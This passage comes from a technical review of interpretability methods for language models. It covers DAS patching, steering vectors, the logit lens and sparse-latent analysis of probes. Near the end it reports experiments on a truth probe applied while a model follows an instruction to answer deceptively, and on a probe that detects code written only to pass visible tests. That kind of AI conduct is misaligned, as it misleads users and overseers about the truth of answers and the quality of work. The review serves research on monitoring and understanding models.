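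They used DAS to learn one direction among the MLP's 3,072 internal numbers and another in the residual stream after the same layer. In each test, they patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, to try to make the model choose the wrong name. They tested on names, objects and sentence templates not used in training. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name (100% means the preference disappeared) and the share of answers that flipped.

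| Patched part | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP converts its 3,072 internal numbers into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect its output. Patching only the part of the learned direction that lies in these disconnected dimensions necessarily had no effect. Yet removing that part from the direction cut the direction's effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the correct name.

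Makelov and colleagues treat the residual-stream direction as their success case. No part of the residual stream was disconnected from all the later layers, so they counted a part as disconnected if it couldn't directly affect where the three main name-copying heads attended. Removing the disconnected part made little difference. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient of those heads' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, and the earlier heads wrote to it. This evidence connects the direction to the heads that write to it and the heads that use it, which the change in output alone doesn't do.

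They expect many MLPs that lie between two communicating components to contain misleading directions. The residual stream that the MLP reads contains the property, so some direction inside the MLP will vary with it. Some other direction can usually write the required signal into the MLP's output. Neither fact requires the MLP to have learned anything about the task. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

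The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. In GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues learned directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. They also showed that, in many layers, the common method of editing facts by making a small change to an MLP's weights is close to patching along such a direction. A successful edit therefore doesn't establish that the edited layer stored the fact.

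### Is it an illusion?

Several of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as discoveries about how networks distribute information. Natural activations usually vary in ways that don't affect the next component, so even a good direction may have a disconnected part. They don't consider this a reason to dismiss the direction.

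Their main example uses a toy network with the same structure as the three-number model, so their calculation also applies here. The model uses the direction of h2, (0, 1, 0). The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.2, 0.4), and using that vector in the patching formula moves the output by 0.4 instead of 2. By Makelov and colleagues' test, the direction would keep only 20% of its effect and look illusory, even though the model uses it.

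That figure depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the connected part spans, which requires a unit vector. The vector (0, 0.2, 0.4) has a length of about 0.45, and rescaling it to length 1 multiplies the effect by five, which restores the full change of 2. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. Even with rescaling, the test can't rule out the misleading direction in this toy network. The network has a single output number, so the connected part of every direction lies along (0, 1, 2), and the misleading direction passes too. An MLP with 768 outputs doesn't have this limitation.

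Their objection to the GPT-2 experiment is harder to dismiss. Patching the learned MLP direction flipped at most 4.2% of answers, although the model performs the task with 91.6% accuracy. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure, since DAS reached about 85% in their own work on another model, even on unfamiliar types of input. Makelov and colleagues had argued that accuracy is too strict a measure for one component among several. A patch that removes nearly half of the model's preference is substantial even if it rarely flips an answer, and patching three such components together would flip it reliably.

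The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as a part of the model. In the table for the three-number model, patching along (1, 0, 1)/√2 raises the output by 2 and patching along (1, 0, −1)/√2 lowers it by 2. One could also describe the model, with the same formula, as having two active directions that always cancel instead of one disconnected number and one dormant number. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but prefer the disconnected-and-dormant description for real MLPs because exact cancellation seems unlikely to be common and because random weights give the same result. They also assume that heads and MLPs are meaningful units. Without that assumption, it would be harder to call a direction inside an MLP illusory.

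The whole-MLP result is good evidence against the narrower claim that GPT-2 transmits name position through this MLP. The patching results don't show whether the canceling directions are interesting structure in their own right. Researchers also still dispute how often DAS finds such directions in practice.

### When part of an activation has more effect than all of it

In the GPT-2 table, patching either learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation that contained it. Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same pattern in published results. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching.

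Their explanation begins with a first-order approximation. Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let g be the gradient of the output halfway between them. Then

effect of patching along u ≈ (u·Δ)(u·g)

effect of patching everything ≈ Δ·g

If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, their separate effects add up to the effect of the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. In the three-number model, where the approximation is exact, the effects of h2, (1, 0, 1)/√2 and (1, 0, −1)/√2 are 2, 2 and −2, which sum to the whole-state effect of 2.

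For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect that any direction can have is

½(Δ·g + |Δ||g|)

and the best direction lies midway between Δ and g. With Δ = (2, 2, 0) and g = (0, 1, 2), the maximum is about 4.16. The patched activation is (0, 0.63, 1.26) and the output is 3.16, although the source's own output is only 1. This direction isn't a cleaner version of h2. It gains most of its effect by writing to h3.

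DAS usually trains with a loss that keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer rises, so it favours directions with large effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and fourteen models of up to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last activation before the output, where patching the whole state must produce the full difference between the two runs. The DAS direction's effect exceeded that difference in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median was 1.6 to 3.0 times the difference, depending on the model. They then trained from the same starting directions with a squared error that was smallest when the patch reproduced the full difference, and the median effect was within 3% of that difference.

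In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Using the full difference between the runs as the target for the squared error didn't solve the problem in these models, because a single site normally carries only part of that difference. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used each site's own whole-state effect as the target, the learned effects came close to the whole-state effects.

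With the same data, site and method, the learned effect can vary greatly with the target, so its size isn't a measurement of the network alone. This is unsurprising, because a loss with its minimum at a certain value tends to produce a result near that value. A direction can also exceed the whole-state effect without training. Outside the name task, the difference of means and the average gradient had total effects of 0.88 and 0.93 times the whole-state effect, while the direction midway between them, which involved no training, had 2.11 times that effect.

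Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested other explanations for the excess. CausalGym's sentence pairs for subject–verb agreement change the noun as well as its number, so a competing effect of the noun might have reduced the whole-state result. But the excess was about the same on pairs that changed only the number. It also generally remained on new sentences, because a direction can act through the same route on every sentence.

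Much of the excess inside the models came from attention. A learned direction can make a later head attend more to the patched token, even if the natural difference between the inputs would leave that attention unchanged. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed attention at its base-run values, 58% of the total excess disappeared, while patching the whole state kept 90% of its total effect.

### Reporting a learned effect

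Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check to accompany any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Inside the network, also measure what the site adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger of the two results as the reference.
2. Report the learned effect divided by the reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
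3. If the reference isn't reliably above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

In every case, they also repeat the learned patch with attention held fixed. The table shows four results from a movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects expressed as multiples of the full difference between the two runs.

| Site | DAS effect | Reference | Ratio | Share of DAS effect lost with fixed attention |
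|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | – | 88% |
| Last activation before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

The references suggest that the model relies more on "sweet" at layer 2 than on "cherished" at layer 10. A researcher who saw only the DAS effects would conclude the opposite. DAS also had an effect at 4,300 sites like the one for "I", where the reference showed none. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04.

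The check needs no gradients and takes at most five patched runs per pair at each site. But inside the network, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched only the last token of each part of the sentence and combined at most two parts, so the reference could miss effects that require patching more tokens or parts.

The ratio also measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the right one. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction has a larger effect than its reference (140.7% versus 123.6%), although several other tests support the direction. The misleading direction in the three-number model has a ratio of exactly 1, because patching the whole activation also changes h2, the number the model uses. Whole-state patching revealed that the MLP direction in GPT-2 was misleading only because the normal route ran outside the MLP. When the normal route lies inside the patched activation, researchers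 have to separate the direction's disconnected and dormant parts and patch them both separately and together.

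## Steering: adding the direction

In patching, another input determines how far an activation moves along a direction. In steering, researchers choose the distance themselves and usually apply the same push to every input:

h′ = h + α·u

Here u is a direction of length 1 and α is the size of the push. A negative α pushes the opposite way. α can take values that don't occur naturally, so steering can change behaviour dramatically, but its effects are harder to interpret than those of a patch.

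### Size, position, layer and score

The size of a push means little until we compare it with the activation. Transformer layers rescale activations to a standard length before using them, so a push of length 10 is drastic for an activation of length 20 and minor for one of length 1,000. A common measure is the ratio

ρ = |h′ − h| / |h|

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), a study of medical questions, used pushes about 0.17 times as long as the activation. A push of that size at a right angle to the activation turns it by about 10 degrees.

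Many papers report steering strength only as a multiplier on a vector that hasn't been scaled to length 1. The vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable* had lengths of about 280 in Gemma-2-9B and 10 to 13 in Mistral-7B, so the same multiplier moved activations by very different distances. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used a more informative unit, the average distance between two languages along the direction, so a strength of 5 moves an activation five times that distance.

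Researchers also choose which tokens to steer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* steers only the final token of the prompt, while Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, add a vector at every token and every layer. Additions at one layer stay in the residual stream, so small additions at many layers can add up to a large one if their vectors are similar. Timing can also matter. In a small test by Liu, steering during the first half of an answer lowered accuracy by 11 points, compared with 7 points for the second half.

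The best layer for steering depends on the property. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) changed Gemma-2-2B's answers from "London" to "Paris" by steering near the end of the network, while steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect. Srivastav found that steering switched Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Chinese most reliably at layers 17 to 23 of 24, but from English to Spanish at layers 5 to 7 as well as 17 to 21. Failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that steering would fail at others.

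The same steering experiment can count as a success or a failure depending on how it is scored. In the three steering conditions Liu examined in detail, 38–56% of the model's answers changed, so steering clearly affected the output. But Liu wanted to correct mistakes, and steering failed by that measure.

### What a successful push establishes

If adding a direction changes the output as intended, there is a causal path from that direction to the output. In the h3 example, such a path existed even though h3 never varies on natural prompts. Even a direction that does vary, predicts the property perfectly and steers the output may play no part in the model's normal answers.

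To see how, add a fifth number to the three-number model. Let h5 be 2 when z is +1 and 0 when z is −1, and let the output be

output = h2 + 2·h3 + max(0, h5 − 5)

On natural prompts h5 never exceeds 2, so the last term is always 0. Adding 8 to h5 makes that term 3 or 5, and the model answers + on every prompt. A researcher who tested only prediction and steering would find that h5 passes both. But adding 2 (the natural difference between the two values of z), subtracting 8, or setting h5 to its average changes nothing.

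Large pushes can cross thresholds like this one in a real network, because many of its units stay inactive until their input is large enough. Restricting the push to the natural range rules out this explanation, but not the others. In the original three-number model, h1 and h3 together form a misleading direction that works even when a patch sets it to a value from a natural run.

### Controls for a steering experiment

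Random directions of equal length are a weak comparison, because activations vary little along most of them and later layers may respond weakly to them. A difference of means computed from shuffled labels, or a direction for an unrelated property, gives a stricter one. The comparison also has to use the same layer, since some layers are much more sensitive than others. Billa measured this sensitivity by adding random vectors 1% as long as the activation and recording how much the output scores changed.

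Testing a range of push sizes in both directions is more informative than testing one large push. If the direction controls a property, positive pushes should increase it and negative ones should decrease it, at least when the pushes are small. But both signs can also change the behaviour in the same way. In the earlier example with the output p + q², pushing q away from 0 in either direction raises the output, so the sign of q doesn't determine whether the output rises or falls.

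Researchers also need to check that the output still makes sense. If steering is scored by the share of Chinese characters in the output, a model that repeats one Chinese character gets a perfect score. Srivastav measured repetition and reports that steering at the final layer of both models tended to produce loops. A multiple-choice score can hide a similar failure, because a push that makes the model always choose option C will appear to correct its mistakes on every question whose answer is C. Liu found a shift toward one option, with that option receiving between 33% and 52% of the steered answers.

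Another check is whether steering also changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. Billa divided the increase in the target answer's probability by the change in predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. For completing sequences such as days of the week, this ratio was 1.31 at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.000 at layer 13.

Floor and ceiling effects can make a working direction seem to change behaviour only one way. To check that the steering code worked, Liu steered a model towards or away from refusing 50 borderline requests. The model refused four of them without steering and nine at the setting that increased refusals most. Steering towards compliance left three to five refusals, but the test could hardly have shown a decrease because there were only four refusals to remove.

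Trying many layers and strengths and reporting only the best result exaggerates the effect, because some settings do well by chance. Choosing the setting on one group of prompts and measuring its effect on another avoids this. The accuracies in *Steerable but Not Decodable* are the best over all the layers and strengths tried, so they are probably somewhat too high.

### A direction for language

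Language is a good test of whether a direction selected by prediction also controls the output. Researchers can easily read a text's language from activations, and can check the output's language without interpreting the text. Srivastav collected activations from 20,000 pairs of sentences and found the 150 perpendicular directions along which the activations varied most. Srivastav then chose the direction whose values differed most between the two languages, as measured by Cohen's d. This choice didn't use any information about the direction's effect on the output.

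The table gives the average share of Chinese characters in Qwen's output after steering at layer 18. The English-to-Chinese pushes were five times the natural gap.

| Steering | No push | Language direction | Random direction, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 0% | 99.4% | 2.7% |
| Chinese to English | 89.0% | 0.1% | 86.6% |

Steering with the direction changed the output language both ways, while random pushes of the same length had almost no effect. Smaller pushes also worked, and those of strength 2 at layers 18 and 20 nearly eliminated Chinese output. The results also held for Spanish, which shares an alphabet with English, and for Llama-3.2-1B. In Llama's late layers, however, random directions also caused some drift between languages, so the evidence that the effect is specific to the language direction is weaker there.

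Steering a model into another language is easier than preserving what it would have said. Srivastav describes the steered text as fluent and faithful in meaning, but the main scores measure only language and repetition. One of the English-to-Spanish examples begins with a misspelt word and then asks what the user's question is about. A stricter control than random directions would also help, because the language direction comes from the 150 directions of greatest variation and the random ones do not. Steering along another of those 150 that hardly differs between languages would show how much of the effect depends on language.

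Ablating the direction on Chinese prompts, by setting its value to the average, left Qwen's output 89% Chinese when done at early or middle layers. At the last layer, it reduced this to 17.6%, and the model mostly answered in English. Srivastav interprets this as the model defaulting to English once the language signal is gone. Ablation at earlier layers may have failed because later layers can recover the language from other tokens or other directions. So even if adding the direction at a layer changes the output language, the model may not need the direction at that layer.

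### Steering when the answer is unreadable

*Steerable but Not Decodable* looked for cases where a model's activations contain the answer but steering fails, and instead mostly found cases where steering works but the answer can't be decoded from the activations. It studied function vectors, which are directions meant to make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. The vector for each task was the average activation over 15 prompts with worked examples minus the average over 15 prompts without them. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples should make it perform the task.

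The experiments covered 12 tasks in six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight prompt templates, and testing each template's vector on the other seven gave 4,032 ordered pairs across all tasks and models. Most vectors that worked on their own template also worked on others. In the base version of Llama, for example, accuracy at naming opposites was 74% both on the vectors' own templates and on other templates.

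The study used the logit lens to check whether the answer was already readable without steering. The lens applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer to show which tokens score highest. It needs no training, so it can't memorise labels as a probe can. The study counted an answer as readable if the correct token was among the top ten on more than 10% of examples at some layer, and counted steering as successful if its average accuracy was above 10%.

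| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Logit lens succeeds** | 58 | 3 |
| **Logit lens fails** | 10 | 1 |

Steering and the logit lens differed most in accuracy on capitals and on naming a word's first letter. On capitals, steering the base version of Llama at layer 4 reached 88% (the average over templates was 67%), while the lens never exceeded 5.6%. On first letters, the instruction-tuned version reached 96% with steering and 4.7% with the lens.

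But the two scores measure different things. The lens scored a success only when the correct token was among its top ten for the next position. Steering usually counted as a success if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, which is an easier test, particularly when the answer is a single letter. The scores for capitals suggest that this difference matters. The lens did best at the last layer, layer 32, where it is essentially the model's own output step. After steering, its highest score was only 7.8%. If that figure also includes the last layer, the steered model was usually not about to produce the scored token, even though it went on to answer correctly. It may have written another word first or started the answer with a different token.

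The study's counts are also inconsistent. The ten cases include Llama on the task of naming a category, such as "animal" for "dog", although its average steering accuracy there was 8.5%, below the study's cut-off. The study also reports that steering matched or beat the lens for every task and model, but under the same cut-offs this can't be true of all three cases in the upper-right cell.

The logit lens is only one decoder, and information may be present in a form that the final output step can't read. Adjusting for differences in scale and offset between layers closed only one of 14 gaps (a larger set than the ten in the table). A small two-layer neural network recovered the answer in five of the ten. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the network ranked the correct answer in its top ten on 91% of held-out examples, compared with 8% for the logit lens and 35% for a control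 trained on shuffled answers.

The remaining five cases are limited evidence that the answer is unreadable. Three involve the colours of objects. There are only a few common colours, so a probe can place the right one in its top ten without using the activation, and the shuffled control scored 88–99%. Even if the activation did contain the answer, a probe could score only slightly higher than the control. A probe trained on more examples and scored on its first choice might succeed where these probes failed.

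Even if no decoder can recover the answer, the function vector for capitals still distinguishes prompts that demonstrate the task from prompts that don't. Its value may predict that difference perfectly without the vector containing the word "Paris". The study similarly concludes that function vectors carry instructions for a computation that later layers perform. When it applied the output step to the vectors themselves, at most 3.5% of the top tokens, averaged across tasks, were correct answers. The results are therefore good evidence that steering can work before an answer is readable, but they don't show that the steering direction predicts nothing.

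### When readability predicts steering

Billa's results seem to show the opposite. Billa also used the logit lens, but tested whether its accuracy could predict which concepts are steerable. Across 24 controlled sets of prompts, each with two possible kinds of answer, the lens's best accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Concepts such as a country's continent scored high on both measures, while whether a number is odd or even scored low on both.

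A similar correlation across layers is partly due to depth, because both the lens and steering tend to work better in later layers. After Billa adjusted for depth, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.51. The prediction across concepts also depended on using similar prompts. In an earlier comparison of tasks with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

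The two studies used different kinds of direction. Billa averaged the activations of prompts with a particular answer, such as "Paris", and subtracted the average for prompts with other answers. Adding this vector has to raise the score of one known token. At a late layer, it changes that score by roughly the amount the output step would give the token if applied to the vector alone, so a method based on the output step should predict the effect well. With a function vector, later layers still have to compute the answer, which differs for each country. Steering can therefore succeed early in the network, where the lens can't decode any answer. Billa's broader suggestion that difference-of-means steering fails when the lens can't decode the concept doesn't hold for function vectors.

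### A decodable failure that steering did not correct

Liu studied the opposite problem, a failure that a probe can detect but steering doesn't fix. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each medical exam question ten times. If at least six answers were correct, Liu labelled any wrong answers longer than 200 tokens "overthinking". Nearly all the wrong answers were that long. The label describes this pattern of answers, not a known cause.

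A linear probe distinguished overthinking errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. Its balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, was 62.3% in the detailed results, although the abstract gives it as 71.6%. The probe identified 34% of the overthinking errors and 90% of the others, so the signal was real but modest. Balanced accuracy was only 54.4% before the model began its answer, so most of the signal appeared during the reasoning.

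Liu then tried 29 fixed steering configurations on 1,273 test questions. They included differences of means, probe weights, steering at several layers, directions taken from the end of the prompt, and combinations of up to five directions. None reliably improved accuracy. The main configuration changed it by −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Steering the activations on every question along a direction shared by all error types lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

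For the main configuration, an equivalence test gives some evidence that any effect was smaller than 2.5 points in either direction (p = 0.039). This is stronger evidence than a non-significant result, which could reflect too little data. Liu estimates that each test had only about 20% power, and argues that 29 near-zero results make a larger benefit extremely unlikely. But the tests aren't independent, because the configurations share the same questions and many use closely related vectors.

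Steering also had limited room to improve accuracy. Liu labelled errors from answers sampled with considerable randomness but ran the main steering tests with very little, and under those conditions the unsteered model answered most overthinking questions correctly. This mismatch alone doesn't explain the failure, because steering lowered accuracy by 6.7 points when Liu repeated one configuration on 300 questions with the original randomness. The refusal control described above shows that the code could change the model's behaviour, but it used later layers and mostly stronger steering, so it doesn't establish that the settings for the medical tests were well chosen.

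The result shows only that adding these fixed vectors in these ways didn't correct the model's mistakes. It doesn't show that the model ignores the direction. When Liu removed the overthinking direction at layer 16, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions, tested on fewer questions, raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with information the model needs for medical reasoning, or that correct reasoning depends on the direction. Either would explain why a probe can use the direction while adding a fixed vector causes as many errors as it corrects.

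A more flexible intervention might still succeed. Liu trained a small neural network to compute a different change for each overthinking activation, moving it towards the average activation for correct answers. This corrected 140 wrong answers and introduced 104 new errors, raising accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025). The gain is encouraging but needs replication, because accuracy without steering varied between 64.0% and 67.4% across runs.

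### When detecting and steering directions differ

Beaglehole and colleagues used the same directions to detect concepts and to steer the model. At each layer, they trained a nonlinear predictor of a concept and calculated its gradient g for each training example. They used the top eigenvector of the average of ggᵀ as the concept's direction. This average has the same form as the matrix G discussed earlier, but it uses gradients of the predictor instead of gradients of the language model's output.

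To detect a concept, they measured the activations along such directions at every layer and combined the values. With Llama-3.1-8B, this method correctly classified 93.8% of examples on a benchmark of hallucinated answers. To steer, they added the top direction at each layer, which worked for many concepts, including human languages, programming languages and Shakespearean English. The results suggest that a direction found for detection is often good enough for steering, although the strength has to be adjusted for each concept and model. A version of the work later appeared in *Science*, as MIT News reported.

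The two directions can still differ, even in a model with a linear output. Take the earlier two-sensor example, with a signal z of +1 or −1 and independent noise n, equally often +0.2 or −0.2. The activation has two numbers,

A = z + n and B = n

and the model's output is A + 2B, which equals z + 3n. Since 3n is at most 0.6 in size, the sign of the output always matches z.

A least-squares probe again has weights (1, −1), and the difference of means is (2, 0). Both directions separate the two classes perfectly, but adding them to the activation has opposite effects on the output. Adding (1, −1) raises the probe's estimate of z but changes the output by 1 − 2 = −1. Adding (2, 0) raises the output by 2, which is enough to turn every − answer into +.

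*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports this kind of reversal in language models. In 15 combinations of model and concept, a direction separated examples well and pointed towards those with the concept, but adding it reduced the concept in the output. The paper identifies such cases without generating text, by measuring how adding a direction changes activations in later layers. Reversing the sign of the affected directions in an existing steering method improved the method's effect by up to 138%. A researcher who tested only the expected sign could have mistaken these directions for ones with no effect.

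### Detecting, steering and removing

In 2026, an independent researcher posted an unreviewed experiment online that tested directions for refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. For each combination of model and behaviour, the researcher found one direction with a difference of means and another with logistic regression. The researcher then tested whether each direction detected the behaviour, whether subtracting the direction during generation reduced the behaviour, and whether projecting it out of the activations reduced the behaviour.

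Every direction passed the steering test, with stronger pushes reducing the behaviour further. The results of removing the directions were mixed.

| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of means | Removing the logistic-regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Increased it by 3 points | Reduced it |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No clear effect |
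| Mistral-7B, refusal | Did not reduce it | Did not reduce it in three of four model checkpoints |

The difference of means for Mistral had an AUC of 0.49, about the same as guessing. This contradicts the post's summary that every direction detected its behaviour well, and it means this case can't show whether removing a good detector affects the output. The other three failures are more relevant. In Gemma, the difference of means detected and steered refusal, but removing it didn't reduce refusals. According to the post, the same was true of the logistic-regression directions for sycophancy in Llama and, at three of four checkpoints, for refusal in Mistral.

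The researcher suggests that a difference of means can mix the direction the model uses with something else that differs between the two groups of prompts, such as their length or formality. Projecting out this mixed direction might then mostly remove the irrelevant part. To test this in Gemma, the researcher first removed the direction along which activations varied most within each group, then recalculated the difference of means. Removing the new direction reduced refusals by 17 points. This fits the explanation, but the post doesn't describe a control with random directions, and the researcher used the same data to choose the proposed rule for when to make this correction.

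The post also overstates the case for removal by treating it as the only test that can prove a direction is causal. Backup components and correlated properties can make removal misleading too. The comparison does illustrate how easily a direction can pass the steering test. Subtracting enough of the direction reduced the behaviour in every case, including the one where its value could not be used to distinguish refusals from compliance.

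## Choosing a sparse set by prediction or by effect

Steering methods and monitors often use several directions at once, such as a dozen SAE latents or a few attention heads. Researchers can choose the set by prediction, keeping the candidates that best track a property, or by effect, keeping those that change the output most. Either way, they usually score candidates one at a time, and those scores can be a poor guide to the effect of ablating or steering the whole set.

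### When effects don't add up

When the three-number model had a redundant copy of h2, zeroing h2 alone changed no answers. Zeroing the copy alone wouldn't either, but zeroing both would destroy every answer. A researcher who ablated one number at a time and counted changed answers would therefore discard both. If a behaviour instead requires both components, removing either one removes the behaviour, so their separate effects add up to twice the joint effect.

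Members of a set can also cancel out. Let a and b be two more copies of h2, and let the output be

h2 + 3a − 3b

Normally a and b cancel, so the output equals h2. Zeroing a changes the output to −2·h2, which reverses every answer, and zeroing b changes it to 4·h2. Each change is three times as large as the change from zeroing h2, so a ranking by size of effect puts a and b first. But zeroing a and b together leaves the output unchanged.

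Keeping the sign of each effect avoids this mistake. The attribution of a set is the sum of its members' attributions, so opposite effects cancel in the sum as they do in the model. But attribution describes the effects of small changes, and will miss a backup component that starts working only after a large change. Researchers have to intervene on the whole set to find its joint effect.

### Separate data and random sets

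A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 10⁵⁴ different sets of 16, so some sets will look effective by luck. If no latent had any real effect and the estimates contained only independent noise, the 16 largest estimates would still average about 3.4 standard errors above zero, but the same latents would average about zero on new prompts. Researchers therefore need to choose the set on one group of prompts and measure its effect on another. If they also use the second group to decide how many latents to keep or how strongly to intervene on them, they need a third group for the final measurement.

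An effect that appears on held-out data may still not be specific to the chosen latents, so researchers also test random sets of the same size. Most latents are inactive on any given prompt, so removing a random set usually changes little and the control is easy to pass. A stricter version draws the random sets from latents that are active on the task and matches them to the chosen set in how much of the activation they remove.

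### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari and colleagues used a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to compare the two ways of choosing latents. The model judged statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements under an instruction to answer deceptively. The probe was a direction that Bürger and colleagues had designed to separate true from false statements, whether or not they contain a negation. Its AUC was 0.98. A logistic-regression probe also performed well, but the latents with the largest weights depended on the regularisation. Only about 4 of the top 30 latents under the strongest penalty were also in the top 30 without a penalty.

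They ranked all 16,384 latents in two ways. The alignment score was |w·d|, where w is the probe's weights and d is the latent's direction. The sensitivity score was the average size of the gradient of

M = score for "True" − score for "False"

with respect to the latent's strength. Neither score takes account of how strongly the latent is usually active. The top 100 latents in the two rankings had 12 in common, and the overlap was 11–14% for lists of between 16 and 200. Random rankings would share fewer than one latent in their top 100, so the overlap is far above chance, but most of the aligned latents were missing from the sensitivity list.

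Latents near the top of both rankings formed the "shared" set. Roughly the top 128 latents in each ranking had 16 in common. Ablating these 16 flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for "probe-only" latents, which ranked high on alignment alone, and 1% for random ones. Ablating 54 shared latents flipped 27%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

The next table compares several sets of 16 with the whole probe direction, using averages over five samples of 600 statements. The probe's reading is the activation's value along the probe direction.

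| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | Removed entirely |
| 16 latents that best reproduce the reading | 17.6% | 40% |
| 16 shared latents | 12.1% | 5% |
| 16 most aligned latents | 6.1% | 16% |
| 16 most sensitive latents | 5.4% | 6% |
| 16 random latents | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18% of answers, so the direction was causal, unlike the unused signal h1. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the 16 shared latents recover two-thirds of this effect. But that figure is a ratio of two flip rates, and the two ablations may flip answers in different ways. Removing the shared latents changed the probe's reading by only 5%, so much of their effect probably came from parts of the activation outside the probe direction. This would also explain how removing 54 shared latents could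 flip more answers than removing the entire direction.

The set in the second row came closest to matching the whole direction, and it was selected without using information about the model's output. Tiwari and colleagues trained a weight between 0 and 1 for each latent to reproduce the probe's reading, with a penalty that pushed most weights towards zero. A latent's contribution to the reading is its alignment multiplied by its strength, so this method favours latents that are both aligned and active. Only 3 of the 16 latents it selected were also among the 16 most aligned. Selecting by prediction therefore produced an effective set once it took activity into account, and the weak result came from selecting by alignment alone.

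The gap between shared and probe-only latents comes partly from how the sets were chosen and scored. Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared latents because M was sensitive to them, excluded the most sensitive latents from the probe-only set, and counted a flip whenever M changed sign. Sensitivity can't be the whole explanation, because ablating the 16 most sensitive latents flipped only 5.4% of answers. A latent can have a steep gradient and still be inactive, in which case ablating it removes nothing. Attribution accounts for whether a latent is active, but Tiwari and colleagues didn't test a set chosen by attribution.

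When latents were chosen on half of the statements and tested on the other half, shared latents flipped 12.2% and probe-only latents 8.5%. Shared latents still flipped more, but the gap shrank from about 7 points to less than 4. Removing more of the activation doesn't explain the difference, because the shared set removed 5.7% of its length, while the 16 most aligned latents removed 13.9%.

Ablating 96 shared latents flipped 31% of answers, but ablating all 126 flipped only 10%, because the last 30 pushed the answers the other way. The model's answers remained as confident as before, so the drop in flips doesn't reflect a breakdown of the model.

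### Flips towards "False"

Removing the shared latents lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33%. Of 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" to 710 and "False" to 90. After the ablation, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. Part of this imbalance arose because the model had given more "True" answers to begin with, but those answers also changed at a higher rate, 12% compared with 4% of the "False" answers.

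Tiwari and colleagues interpret the shift as the loss of evidence that a statement is true. But a latent that makes the word "True" more likely on every statement would produce much the same pattern. The model also only weakly followed the instruction to deceive, since it answered "True" to almost everything. The experiment shows that these latents help produce "True" answers in this setting, but not that they represent truth or take part in deception.

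Before interpreting such a decomposition, researchers have to check that the SAE has captured the probe's signal. Tiwari and colleagues tried the same analysis on a probe for Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass only the visible tests. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the difference that the probe relied on. Ablating the aligned latents flipped about a third of the probe's predictions when it ran on the reconstruction but almost none when it ran on the original activation, so those latents explained little about how the probe classifies original activations.

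### Input scores and output scores

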